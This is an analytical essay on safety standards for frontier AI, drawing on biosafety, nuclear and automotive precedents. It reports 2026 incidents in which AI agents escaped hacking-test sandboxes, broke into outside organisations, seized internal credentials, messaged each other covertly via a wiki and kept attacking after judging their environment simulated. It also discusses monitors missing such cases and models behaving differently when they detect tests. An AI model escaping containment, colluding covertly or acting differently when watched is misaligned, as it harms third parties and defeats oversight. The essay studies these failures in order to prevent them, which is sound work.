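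The cost of security also creates an awkward incentive to publish model weights. A developer that keeps its weights private must pay for guards, isolated networks and background checks, and it can avoid most of that cost by releasing them. Government testing may add to the incentive. According to Park, in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*, the voluntary testing scheme presented to companies in August 2026 leaves out open models.

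A standard could correct this by treating publication of a model as equivalent to its theft by every attacker at once. Before release, the developer would have to show that the risks are acceptable with all refusals removed and no monitoring. Most small models would pass easily. A model that needs SL3 protection because it could help beginners plan a biological attack would fail, unless equally capable weights were already public. Supporters of open models may object that this would put the most capable models in the hands of a few companies. It would have that effect for as long as those models remained dangerous without safeguards, but the developer could apply again once vaccines, software repairs or other defences had reduced the potential harm from misuse.

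## How should a standard keep systems contained during development and testing?

A standard would have to limit what a system can reach while its developer is still finding out what it can do, because protecting a model from theft doesn't stop it from breaking into other people's computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company's models got out of a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Nine days after OpenAI first disclosed this, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its own models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Biology laboratories have worked on a similar containment problem for decades.

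### Four levels for microbes

The United States and many other countries grade laboratory work by four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill and requires little more than a sink, an easily cleaned bench and a ban on eating. At level 2, for moderate hazards such as salmonella, the laboratory restricts access, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for work that could splash or spray. Level 3 is for microbes that can kill people who breathe them in, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Air flows only inwards, and people enter through two sets of self-closing doors. At level 4, staff work in sealed cabinets or in suits with their own air supply, because microbes such as the Marburg virus are often fatal and have no approved vaccine or treatment.

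A microbe belongs at a higher biosafety level if it infects people easily, makes them very ill, spreads through the air or resists treatment. The level also depends on the type of work. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US laboratories could test patients' swabs at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus. Similarly, a model needs less containment when it is correcting spelling than when it is taking a hacking test with its safeguards switched off.

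US guidance also tells laboratories to keep a new microbe at level 4 if it closely resembles one already there, until there is enough evidence to move it down. This rule is narrower than starting every unknown virus at the highest level, and probably more useful for AI, where almost every new model has a close relative. A standard could require each new model to be contained as strictly as its most dangerous relative from the first day of training. Developers have tended to guard prototypes less than products. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company's research workloads often lack the safeguards of its commercial services, and the break-in at Hugging Face was carried out mainly by a prototype it never intended to release.

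### ISO 35001

The biosafety levels specify what protection the work needs, but someone also has to make sure that protection is in place and maintained. ISO 35001, published in 2019, is a management-system standard for organisations that work with, store, transport or dispose of hazardous biological material. It has the same clause structure as ISO's other management-system standards.

Suppose a laboratory that follows ISO's biorisk management standard wants to grow a drug-resistant strain of tuberculosis. It first assesses what could go wrong, including theft as well as accidental infection. It defines the work it will allow, chooses controls, and checks that the staff are competent, with help from a specialist adviser. Once the work begins, it keeps an inventory, maintains its equipment, rehearses for emergencies and investigates accidents. National rules and the laboratory's own risk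 assessment determine the biosafety level, so the standard doesn't have to set one and can comply with ISO's ban on performance levels.

ISO 35001 is the nearest existing model for containment because it applies to organisations that deliberately keep something dangerous. A laboratory that grows tuberculosis expects the bacteria to be dangerous, just as a developer testing a model's ability to hack expects the model to be dangerous. ISO 9001 fits less well because, under it, a dangerous product counts as a mistake.

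### Barriers that assume the last one failed

Nuclear engineers plan for the failure of each barrier. In 1996, advisers to the IAEA set out five levels of "defence in depth". Careful design prevents most faults, and instruments detect the rest early. Safety systems such as emergency cooling control the accidents that the designers foresaw. Further measures limit the damage if those systems fail, and emergency services protect the public if radiation escapes. The levels help only if no single cause can defeat several of them. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami flooded both the backup generators and the electrical equipment that distributed their power.

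For an agent under test, the five levels might be a task it can solve without leaving the sandbox, a monitor that notices attempts to leave, a network that blocks them, an engineer who can stop the run, and a quick warning to anyone the agent reaches. But Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in its tests it was "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

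### Requirements for each run

Suppose the developer of the bug-fixing agent wants to know whether the agent could break into a hospital's network. The developer builds a fictional hospital's network on a few machines and plans to run the agent against it 1,000 times over a weekend.

Before the first run, the developer should write down the scope, which covers the targets, the permitted actions, the network boundaries and the person in charge, and give it to the agent. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If the agent is told instead that it has no access, that may be false, and the agent could then mistake a real hospital for part of the exercise. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that running models with the instructions and software that customers get could reduce their tendency to attack out-of-scope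 systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. That is a large effect for a measure that takes little effort, though OpenAI has an interest in reporting that its products are safer than its experiments.

The developer should also confirm that the task can be solved within the scope. Agents that cannot reach their target often look for another way to finish, and both companies traced some of the worst behaviour to broken or impossible tasks.

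Least access means each run gets only the connections and passwords it needs, and loses them when the run ends. The fictional hospital doesn't need a route to the developer's payroll system. The 1,000 runs also should not all share one password, because an engineer could not tell which agent had used it. In early July, OpenAI stopped giving new research workloads a shared login after agents used it to take control of an internal service.

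Someone has to verify the isolation before the run starts. A level 3 laboratory must verify its containment before it opens and test it again every year. Anthropic asks its partners to check the configuration before every evaluation and to allow no outside connection except to the model. It also asks them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. An auditor could ask for the result of each check and confirm that the check was done before the run started.

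Monitoring has to be live. Anthropic used to review a sample of transcripts after the fact, which is a poor way to find rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs in its first search involved a break-in, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them. Anthropic later estimated that each run with a break-in involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given a live monitor and a person on call plenty of time to intervene.

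The monitor should examine actions and network traffic as well as the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic replayed the incidents, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but monitors that read the reasoning afterwards missed the most worrying case. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this conclusion as true.

An alert is of little use if the people who receive it can wait for proof before acting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule under which the most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on continuing the activity, as Columbia's engineers needed. Staff also need the means to act. OpenAI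 says it is building tools that would halt a whole class of tests at once, and end a test if nobody responds to the alert. Because a tool that can stop one run may fail on 1,000, a standard should require a drill with the real tools.

The last duty is to notify the people affected quickly, so that a hospital, for example, can change its passwords on the day a break-in is discovered. The EU Code's deadlines for serious incidents apply to reports to the authorities, so a standard should add a separate duty to warn the victim, perhaps within 24 hours of the first credible evidence. Anthropic found its first three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the organisations the following Monday. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in an earlier case OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks after a group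 of its agents had taken over a wiki to leave each other messages.

A standard should also require developers to disclose near misses, even though there may be no victim to warn. In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Other developers could test their agents for the same behaviour if they knew about it.

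### Where the comparison with laboratories breaks down

A microbe escapes through a small gap in a laboratory's door seal only if the air happens to carry it there, so engineers can measure the leak and estimate the risk. But an AI agent can search for a gap in its sandbox, and keep searching for 34 hours. A low rate of accidental leaks is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox will contain an agent, and the developer has to test the sandbox with something that is trying to get out.

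Agents can also pass on what they learn. The OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, files and passwords, so one agent's discovery became available to others. If each of 1,000 isolated runs has a one in 10,000 chance of escape, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one will escape. If the agents can communicate, the first to find a gap may help the others escape too. A standard should therefore treat unauthorised communication between runs as a containment failure, even if nothing has escaped.

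The other difference is that an agent needs tools to be useful. A scientist can study a virus without giving it any, but an agent that cannot download software libraries or read documentation will fix few bugs. Each of those services is also a possible escape route. OpenAI's agents had no direct access to the internet but reached it through an internal service that supplied them with software. Containment as strict as a level 4 laboratory's would remove that service and, with it, much of the reason for testing an agent. OpenAI's revised rules instead allow high-risk workloads to use only a cached copy of the web, and only for workflows that need it. The developer should assess each tool as part of the barrier, since a badly secured tool can let an agent out of an otherwise well-built sandbox.

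### What went wrong in 2026

OpenAI had several chances to stop before July. In late May, an internal team saw agents using their improvised message board and getting internet access against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the internal software service. They closed the gaps they knew of, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day.

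Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that the intruder was probably its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", and OpenAI's own chronology supports this.

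Anthropic's failure was simpler. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, the models had internet access even though they had been told they did not. Anthropic investigated only after it read OpenAI's disclosure. The two organisations it could initially contact had not noticed the break-ins either.

| Incident | Missing requirement | Time until the developer noticed | What the developer changed |
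|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July | independent barriers, a duty to stop when in doubt, and conditions for restarting | 11 days after the agents reached the internet on 8 July, though a related alert came on 27 June | two separate layers of network isolation, wider monitoring, the 30-minute rule, and clearer authority to stop and restart |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations, from April | verified isolation, a written scope and live monitoring | up to about three months | isolation checks before every hacking test, explicit scope, live blocking, and the same rules for outside testers |
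| An early Anthropic model breaks into third-party systems, January | the same three | about seven months, because the first search missed it | a search of about 481 million transcripts, and new tests for this behaviour before release |

Most of this information comes from the companies themselves, and their first accounts can be wrong. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. The company later thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that let them continue. When researchers replayed the worst case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Isolation would have prevented the harm under either explanation, but a developer that accepted the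 first one might have fixed the network without changing the model.

Outside investigators have had some access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, which they report on in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight weeks. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs taught the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work. It concedes a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

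A standard could require the narrower kind of inquiry before a test restarts. This might have made more difference at OpenAI than a duty to stop. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June and restarted it a week later, the agents could still have found the separate flaw they used in July. With an inquiry required, someone outside the testing team would have had to establish how the agents took control, what they had told each other and which other routes remained before anyone could restart the test. The investigators would probably have found the message board, and two days would hardly have been enough to deal with it.

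### Would an existing standard have caught this?

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification a year before the earliest of its four incidents. The standard has no control for isolating a model during tests, so the incidents don't show that the auditors were careless.

ISO/IEC 27001 comes closer, with controls for dividing networks, separating test systems from live ones and managing suppliers. An auditor who applied those controls to the test environment might have asked how Anthropic knew that internet access was blocked. But the standard starts from risks to the organisation's own information, and Anthropic's tests ran on machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. Anthropic says a test range that contains only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". The tests harmed outsiders whose information was not in Anthropic's risk assessment.

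The Pentagon's CMMC requires suppliers to block network traffic by default, which would have closed the open connection, but it covers only systems that handle the Pentagon's information or protect systems that do. The EU Code's sandboxing measures are aimed at theft and unauthorised release, and its full risk assessment would not have covered OpenAI's prototype, which was never going on the market.

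A biosafety rule requires laboratories to verify their containment before work begins. The same check would very likely have caught all four of Anthropic's incidents, and it would only have required trying to open an outside web page from the test machine. Such a check would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents used flaws that even the software's maker did not know about. To guard against unknown flaws, a developer needs a second barrier of a different kind and staff who stop the run when the first barrier fails.

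A supplier's mistake can also affect several developers at once. The Record reports that a misconfiguration by Irregular let an OpenAI model reach the internet too, where it compromised a website that shared a name with its fictional target. Irregular says it is writing a white paper on running such tests safely. In Anthropic's case, neither the company nor its outside tester knew the connection was open. A standard should therefore apply to the outside tester as well as the developer, and make one of them responsible for the final check.

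### Cost and realism

Containment takes time and money. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests, and it paused some of its own training for several weeks. Accidents are also expensive to investigate. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At 20%, the same money would have paid to monitor runs costing $20 million to $75 million. These figures don't include anything Hugging Face spent.

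Pausing tests also sets back safety work, because the developer stops learning how dangerous its models are. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new environments first, and a standard could require developers to resume that work first after any pause.

The more difficult objection is that strict containment makes tests less realistic. A model in a sealed sandbox may fail at a task it could complete with ordinary internet access, leading the developer to underestimate it. The model may also behave differently if it suspects a simulation. In Anthropic's reconstruction of its worst incident, the model involved took harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is rightly cautious about what this implies for real systems, since the newer models were correct that they were in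 a simulation.

Most capability tests don't need the live internet. The developer can copy the websites and software that a task needs into the sandbox, and check that a skilled person could solve the task with them. This takes work, and the copies go out of date, but a file missing from the sandbox is easier to fix than the harm done if the system being tested breaks into another company's computers.

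A few tests may need access to real systems, and a standard should allow them as exceptions. The owner of each target would agree in writing, the network would permit connections only to listed addresses, and a person with no stake in the result would approve the run. Someone with a working way to stop the test would also have to watch it throughout. Authorising internet access is not enough to keep a model within the test's scope. When the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave an Anthropic model internet access for a hacking test, the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates that case at the same level on its loss-of-control scale as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If the developer cannot show beforehand that its monitor detects and halts actions outside the scope, the test should stay in the sandbox.

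## What would safety by design require of a developer?

Under safety by design, a developer first tries to make the agent itself less dangerous, then uses sandboxes, monitors and filters to deal with the danger that remains. A sandbox keeps a dangerous agent away from other people's computers, but it doesn't make the agent any less dangerous if it gets out.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is a guide for committees that write safety requirements. It defines inherently safe design as measures that eliminate hazards or reduce risks by changing "the design or operating characteristics of the product or system". It ranks these measures first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. The firm whose life-jacket buckles cracked in the cold could design a jacket that pulls over the head and has no buckle. Failing that, it could add a second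 strap. A label warning customers not to store the jacket in an unheated boathouse would be the last resort, because customers may not read it. The guide ranks design above guards because features built into a product are likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards can fail.

Chemical engineers have followed this approach since the 1970s, when Trevor Kletz introduced it with the motto "What you don't have, can't leak". Ellis's *Making Facilities Safer by Design* contrasts it with "bolt-on" protection. Engineers usually list four ways to apply the approach: keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant. In 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked tonnes of methyl isocyanate and killed thousands of people. The plant had a cooling system, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it,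 but all three were out of use or inadequate that night. The chemical was only an intermediate in making the pesticide, so the plant did not need to store tonnes of it.

### Why a filter is a guard

Most safeguards on today's models are guards in this sense. The developer trains the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, and may add smaller models, called classifiers, that check requests and answers and block some of them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, object that these measures leave the capability in the underlying model. An attacker can recover it with a cleverly worded request or, with access to the weights, by training the model further (fine-tuning).

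| Priority in Guide 51 | Chemical plant | Bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | store less of the toxic chemical | leave attack techniques out of the training data, or give the agent no means of changing live systems |
| Guards | a scrubber that neutralises leaks | a classifier that blocks requests to attack a hospital |
| Information for users | warning signs | terms of use that forbid attacks |

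A developer could argue that refusal training also counts as design because it changes the weights. A fair test is how easily someone can undo it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning (each step is one small adjustment to the weights). A standard could count a measure as design only if it survives a stated amount of fine-tuning.

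The order of priority is harder to follow when the hazard is also what customers are paying for. Customers and attackers both want the bug-fixing agent because it finds flaws in code. Guide 51 allows for this by accepting guards where design cannot "reasonably" remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough. A developer in a hurry may interpret "reasonably" so loosely that it rejects most design changes. A standard could require the developer to record, for each dangerous capability, which design options it considered, what each would have cost and why it rejected them. If the file showed that the developer had chosen a classifier without first considering design changes, the auditor could record a nonconformity.

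### Levels for cars and shutdown valves

Older industries grade hazards to decide how much risk reduction they need. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, rates each hazard by severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter) and controllability (how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm).

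Suppose engineers are grading the risk of both headlights failing at the same time. They rate severity at 3 out of 3 because a crash could kill, and exposure at 3 out of 4 because the car spends a modest share of its time on dark roads. They rate controllability at 2 out of 3, where 3 is the hardest to control, because most drivers would manage to stop. The ratings add up to 8, which means level B. A total of 7 means level A, 9 means level C, and 10 means level D, the strictest. A sudden loss of steering at high speed would be level D. Higher levels require more rigorous design work and testing.

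IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, limits how often a system may fail at each of its four levels. At level 1, an emergency shutdown system must work at least nine out of ten times it is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, so a level 4 system must fail less than once in 10,000 demands. For equipment that runs continuously, the limit falls from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 to one in 100 million hours at level 4.

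Engineers can estimate such rates for valves and relays because they have decades of data on how these parts wear out. Software does not wear out, so for software the standard relies largely on prescribed development and testing methods, which suit neural networks poorly. Sovrano and Masetti (2022) report in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at level 2 or above, partly because AI makes software harder to understand, predict and verify. They knew of only one safety standard that left room for AI, ISO 26262, and only because it did not mention AI.

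Both standards also deal mainly with faults, but a language model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus has not malfunctioned. A separate standard for cars, ISO 21448, covers foreseeable misuse and hazards in a system that works as built, such as a camera that cannot see through fog. It is therefore a closer precedent for general-purpose AI.

### Can anyone rate a language model?

The objection that nobody understands language models well enough to grade them comes from Siméon Campos. In *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, he tried to apply the three car ratings to them. His doubts about severity and separate parts concern the first two ratings, severity and exposure. He took exposure to mean the chance that the failure of one part leads to an accident, which is not quite ISO 26262's definition. He was less pessimistic about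 controllability, which he thought assessors could probably estimate from how closely people supervise the system, although he saw supervision declining.

Later work has weakened both doubts without removing them. Developers now test for specific capabilities, but the results are often inconclusive. O'Brien and colleagues recount that Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain weapons. This is a sensible precaution, but it is not a severity rating. On separate parts, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that confines chosen knowledge to a known subset of a model's weights, which the developer can then erase. The experiments covered biology in a model trained on Wikipedia and one language in a bilingual model trained on simple stories,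 neither of which is close to a frontier model.

A developer could measure controllability much as car makers do. ISO 26262 gives its best rating to hazards that at least 99% of drivers could avoid and its worst to hazards that fewer than 90% could avoid. A developer could stage 100 unannounced drills in which the bug-fixing agent starts to delete a database, and count how often the person on duty stops it in time. The result would apply only to that agent, at that speed and with that number of agents per supervisor, all of which an auditor can check.

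Campos proposed three criteria that would make AI risks manageable. A system should be interpretable, meaning that people can reasonably predict what it will do by looking only at its internal states. It should be boundable, so that it fails with no more than a certain probability or only within predictable limits. He compares this to being sure that a person runs slower than 100 km/h without knowing exactly how fast. Finally, the system should be corrigible, so that people can shut it down or change its objective at any time.

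Interpretability of this kind does not exist for large models. Rathi and Radford used sparse autoencoders, which pick out patterns inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts, to find medical words in training text, but recognising a topic is much easier than predicting behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a more modest aim, "monitorability", which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions. Developers can help preserve it by hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, which OpenAI advises, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If the graders rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, the model might learn to omit signs of unsafe behaviour from the text. Hiding the reasoning takes little effort, and a standard could require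 it now.

The timed drill that checks whether engineers can stop a run also partly tests corrigibility, but a successful drill doesn't prove that the system would never resist. Developers can try to establish bounds by testing, which works for some failures but not others.

Campos would not allow further development until models met his criteria. No frontier model meets them, so the rule would have stopped the field in 2023 and would still stop it today. People who expect a catastrophe may accept that, but a standards committee that works by consensus and includes developers almost certainly would not. The committee could more realistically require developers to report their evidence on each criterion and to use stricter safeguards where the evidence is weak.

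### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose a developer wants to show that its agent deletes the wrong file in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, the same figure as the limit for a level 4 shutdown system. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of passing *n* trials in a row would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at 29,956 trials. A developer that runs about 30,000 trials without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. If it sees one failure, it needs about 47,000 trials in total for the same confidence.

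As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed to demonstrate a given failure rate is three divided by that rate. For a rate of one in 10,000, that means 30,000 trials. A computer can run that many file-handling tests in a weekend, but the biology test would need 30,000 hours of volunteers' time, or about 15 working years, to reach the same confidence. To show that a continuously running system meets the level 4 limit of one failure in 100 million hours, a developer would need 300 million hours without a failure, or more than three years of running 10,000 copies at once. Even a failure rate of one in 10,000 may be too high, because a service with 10 million uses a day would still fail 1,000 times a day.

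The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real uses. For accidents such as deleting the wrong file, a developer can approximate this by copying tasks from its customers. But attackers do not choose requests at random. Suppose a strange phrase overrides the agent's training, and an ordinary customer would type it once in a trillion requests. The developer would almost certainly not find it in 30,000 trials, or even in 30 million. An attacker who discovers it can use it every time, and once he posts it online, so can everyone else. The failure rate then depends on what attackers know, which a sample taken before release cannot measure.

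A model that can detect tests causes a different problem. Suppose it misbehaves in one of every 100 uses, except when it detects a test, and it detects 99.9% of tests. The chance of a failure in any one trial is then one in 100,000, so there is a 74% chance that 30,000 trials will produce no failures. With no failures, the developer would report a failure rate below one in 10,000, although the rate in real use is one in 100.

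The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's training guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. The same arithmetic suggests how strict these thresholds should be. If a model recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, the developer needs twice as many trials. At 90%, the developer needs ten times as many, and at 99.9%, a thousand times as many, or 30 million. The recognition rate is hard to measure, though, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

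Test counts can therefore support a claim about ordinary accidents, but not a claim about attackers or about a model that behaves differently when watched. A developer has more reason to remove the hazard itself in those two cases.

### Leaving hazards out of the training data

A model trained on no text about a dangerous technique is less likely to be able to explain it. The EU's Code of Practice lists filtering training data as a possible safety measure, and there is now some evidence of how well it works.

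O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text about biology that could be useful for weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then flagged every document in the training data that contained at least two of these terms. The strictest version of the filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small classifier to identify and keep the harmless documents among those flagged for the last phase. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

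The filtered models scored much lower on questions about dangerous biology, near chance on one of the two kinds of test, but did no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods.

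This is a good result, but the attack took only 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a serious attacker could use far more computing time. The questions also measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what it takes to make a weapon. Someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would have scored 46% on the original questions, so the researchers removed those that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models could still use the answer when it was in a passage they were given. An agent that can search the web may therefore find much of what the filter removed, though its user could find it too. A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, helped with this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

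Removing whole documents also wastes harmless text. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead, so a travel guide could stay in the data after losing a sentence about malaria drugs. They lacked the computing power to train models large enough to have dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. Both methods became more effective as models grew, but the trend may not continue up to frontier models, which are much larger.

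In the experiment, models trained on filtered tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, though one might expect a model with no knowledge of a danger to be bad at refusing to discuss it.

Removing knowledge can make a model less useful, depending on what the developer removes. Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered health questions correctly about a tenth as often as unfiltered ones, which was the aim of the experiment but would be a serious defect in a product. Under Guide 51, committees should take care that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable one, and a model without knowledge of virology might mislead a nurse during an outbreak. When labels are unreliable, the developer must also choose between a lenient filter that misses dangerous text and a strict one that removes useful text. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering*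 removed the target knowledge more effectively than filtering did when some labels were wrong.

Filtering training data is least promising against hacking. A developer could remove exploit code from the data used to train its bug-fixing agent, but an agent that understands software well enough to repair a flaw can often work out how to exploit it.

A standard should still require developers to filter out a few narrow subjects, such as methods for making viruses more transmissible, or explain why they do not. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering in public, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they evaluated the result. The standard should also require records of these details, the filter's error rate on a sample labelled by experts, and the results of a fine-tuning attack, because an auditor would need all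 of them.

### Less capability, less autonomy

Another of Kletz's options was to replace a dangerous substance with a safer one. A developer can do the same by using a weaker or narrower model when it is good enough for the task. A hotel chatbot doesn't need the ability to find flaws in software, and a small model trained on hotel questions would also be cheaper to run.

A developer can also build less autonomy into the product. The bug-fixing agent could write and explain a repair, which a separate program would install after an engineer approves it. If the agent has no function for changing live systems, an attacker cannot make it use one. This differs from containment, where the function exists but something blocks it. Customers will complain that approvals are slow, and engineers who receive 200 repairs a day will soon approve them without reading them. A standard could limit the number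 of approvals per person or reserve approvals for changes that are hard to reverse.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest an approach that could suit a developer who keeps its weights private. The model learns nothing about the dangerous subject, and the developer keeps that knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can reach, so a vaccine researcher would get full answers that an anonymous customer would not. The developer could also close the database quickly, whereas it cannot easily remove knowledge from a trained model.

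Some researchers want to go further by building systems that do not act at all. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system would have no reason to break out of a sandbox. But a customer can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly queries it for the next step and carries out the answers. Non-agentic design would therefore protect better against a model with its own goals than against a malicious user. It could also be useful for monitors, which judge other systems' actions but do not need to act themselves.

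### Proposals for guarantees

Engineers can prove some properties of software mathematically, and a 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI, led by David Dalrymple, would extend this to AI systems. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The verifier would provide the bounds Campos wanted without requiring 30,000 trials.

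For the bug-fixing agent, a verifier might prove that a repair never changes the table of patients' allergies. That property is exact and concerns a few hundred lines of code. Nobody can yet state "does not help anyone attack a hospital" that precisely, because it depends on who asks, what they already know and what they do next. The proof would also hold only where its model of the world is accurate, and attackers look for whatever the model leaves out.

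A standard could require proofs where they are practical, such as for the small program that checks the agent's permissions before the agent reaches a database. Guide 51 would class that program as a guard, and it ranks guards below design because built-in features tend to keep working. That is a safe assumption when engineers understand the features. But nobody fully understands what a model trained on filtered data has failed to learn, so a verified guard may well be more reliable than the filtering. A standard should ask for design measures first but should not let a developer drop its guards because it has filtered its data.

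### Safety cases

A developer has to decide whether all these measures together are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the bug-fixing agent, the main claim might be that customers cannot use it to take down a hospital's network. The developer could support this by claiming that the agent cannot find new flaws in hospital software and that a monitor would catch anyone who tried. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a reader who notices that the capability test included no hospital software can see which part of the argument fails.

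*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four categories. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Inability is the closest to safety by design and the easiest to test, but it becomes harder to argue with each more capable generation of models. The other arguments depend on control measures or on trust in the system or in AI advisers.

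Developers usually face the question of safety just before release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that they should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and the break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased prototype supports this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls those an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

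The proposal does include some firm requirements. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on a Chinese technology site. The managers responsible for the run would also be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. Developers would have to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models, so that they could undo its effects. Otherwise, a fault in one model could pass into its successors long after the developer had deleted the original model.

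By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to customers. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they omit the earlier stages of training, when data would be filtered. All the reviewers named in the Chinese report work for OpenAI. If they read the same document, written by the team that wants to continue, three vetoes may provide little more protection than one, just as extra barriers add little when they can all fail from the same cause.

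The best-known objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find some. In 2006, for example, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had missed the hazard that led to the fire.

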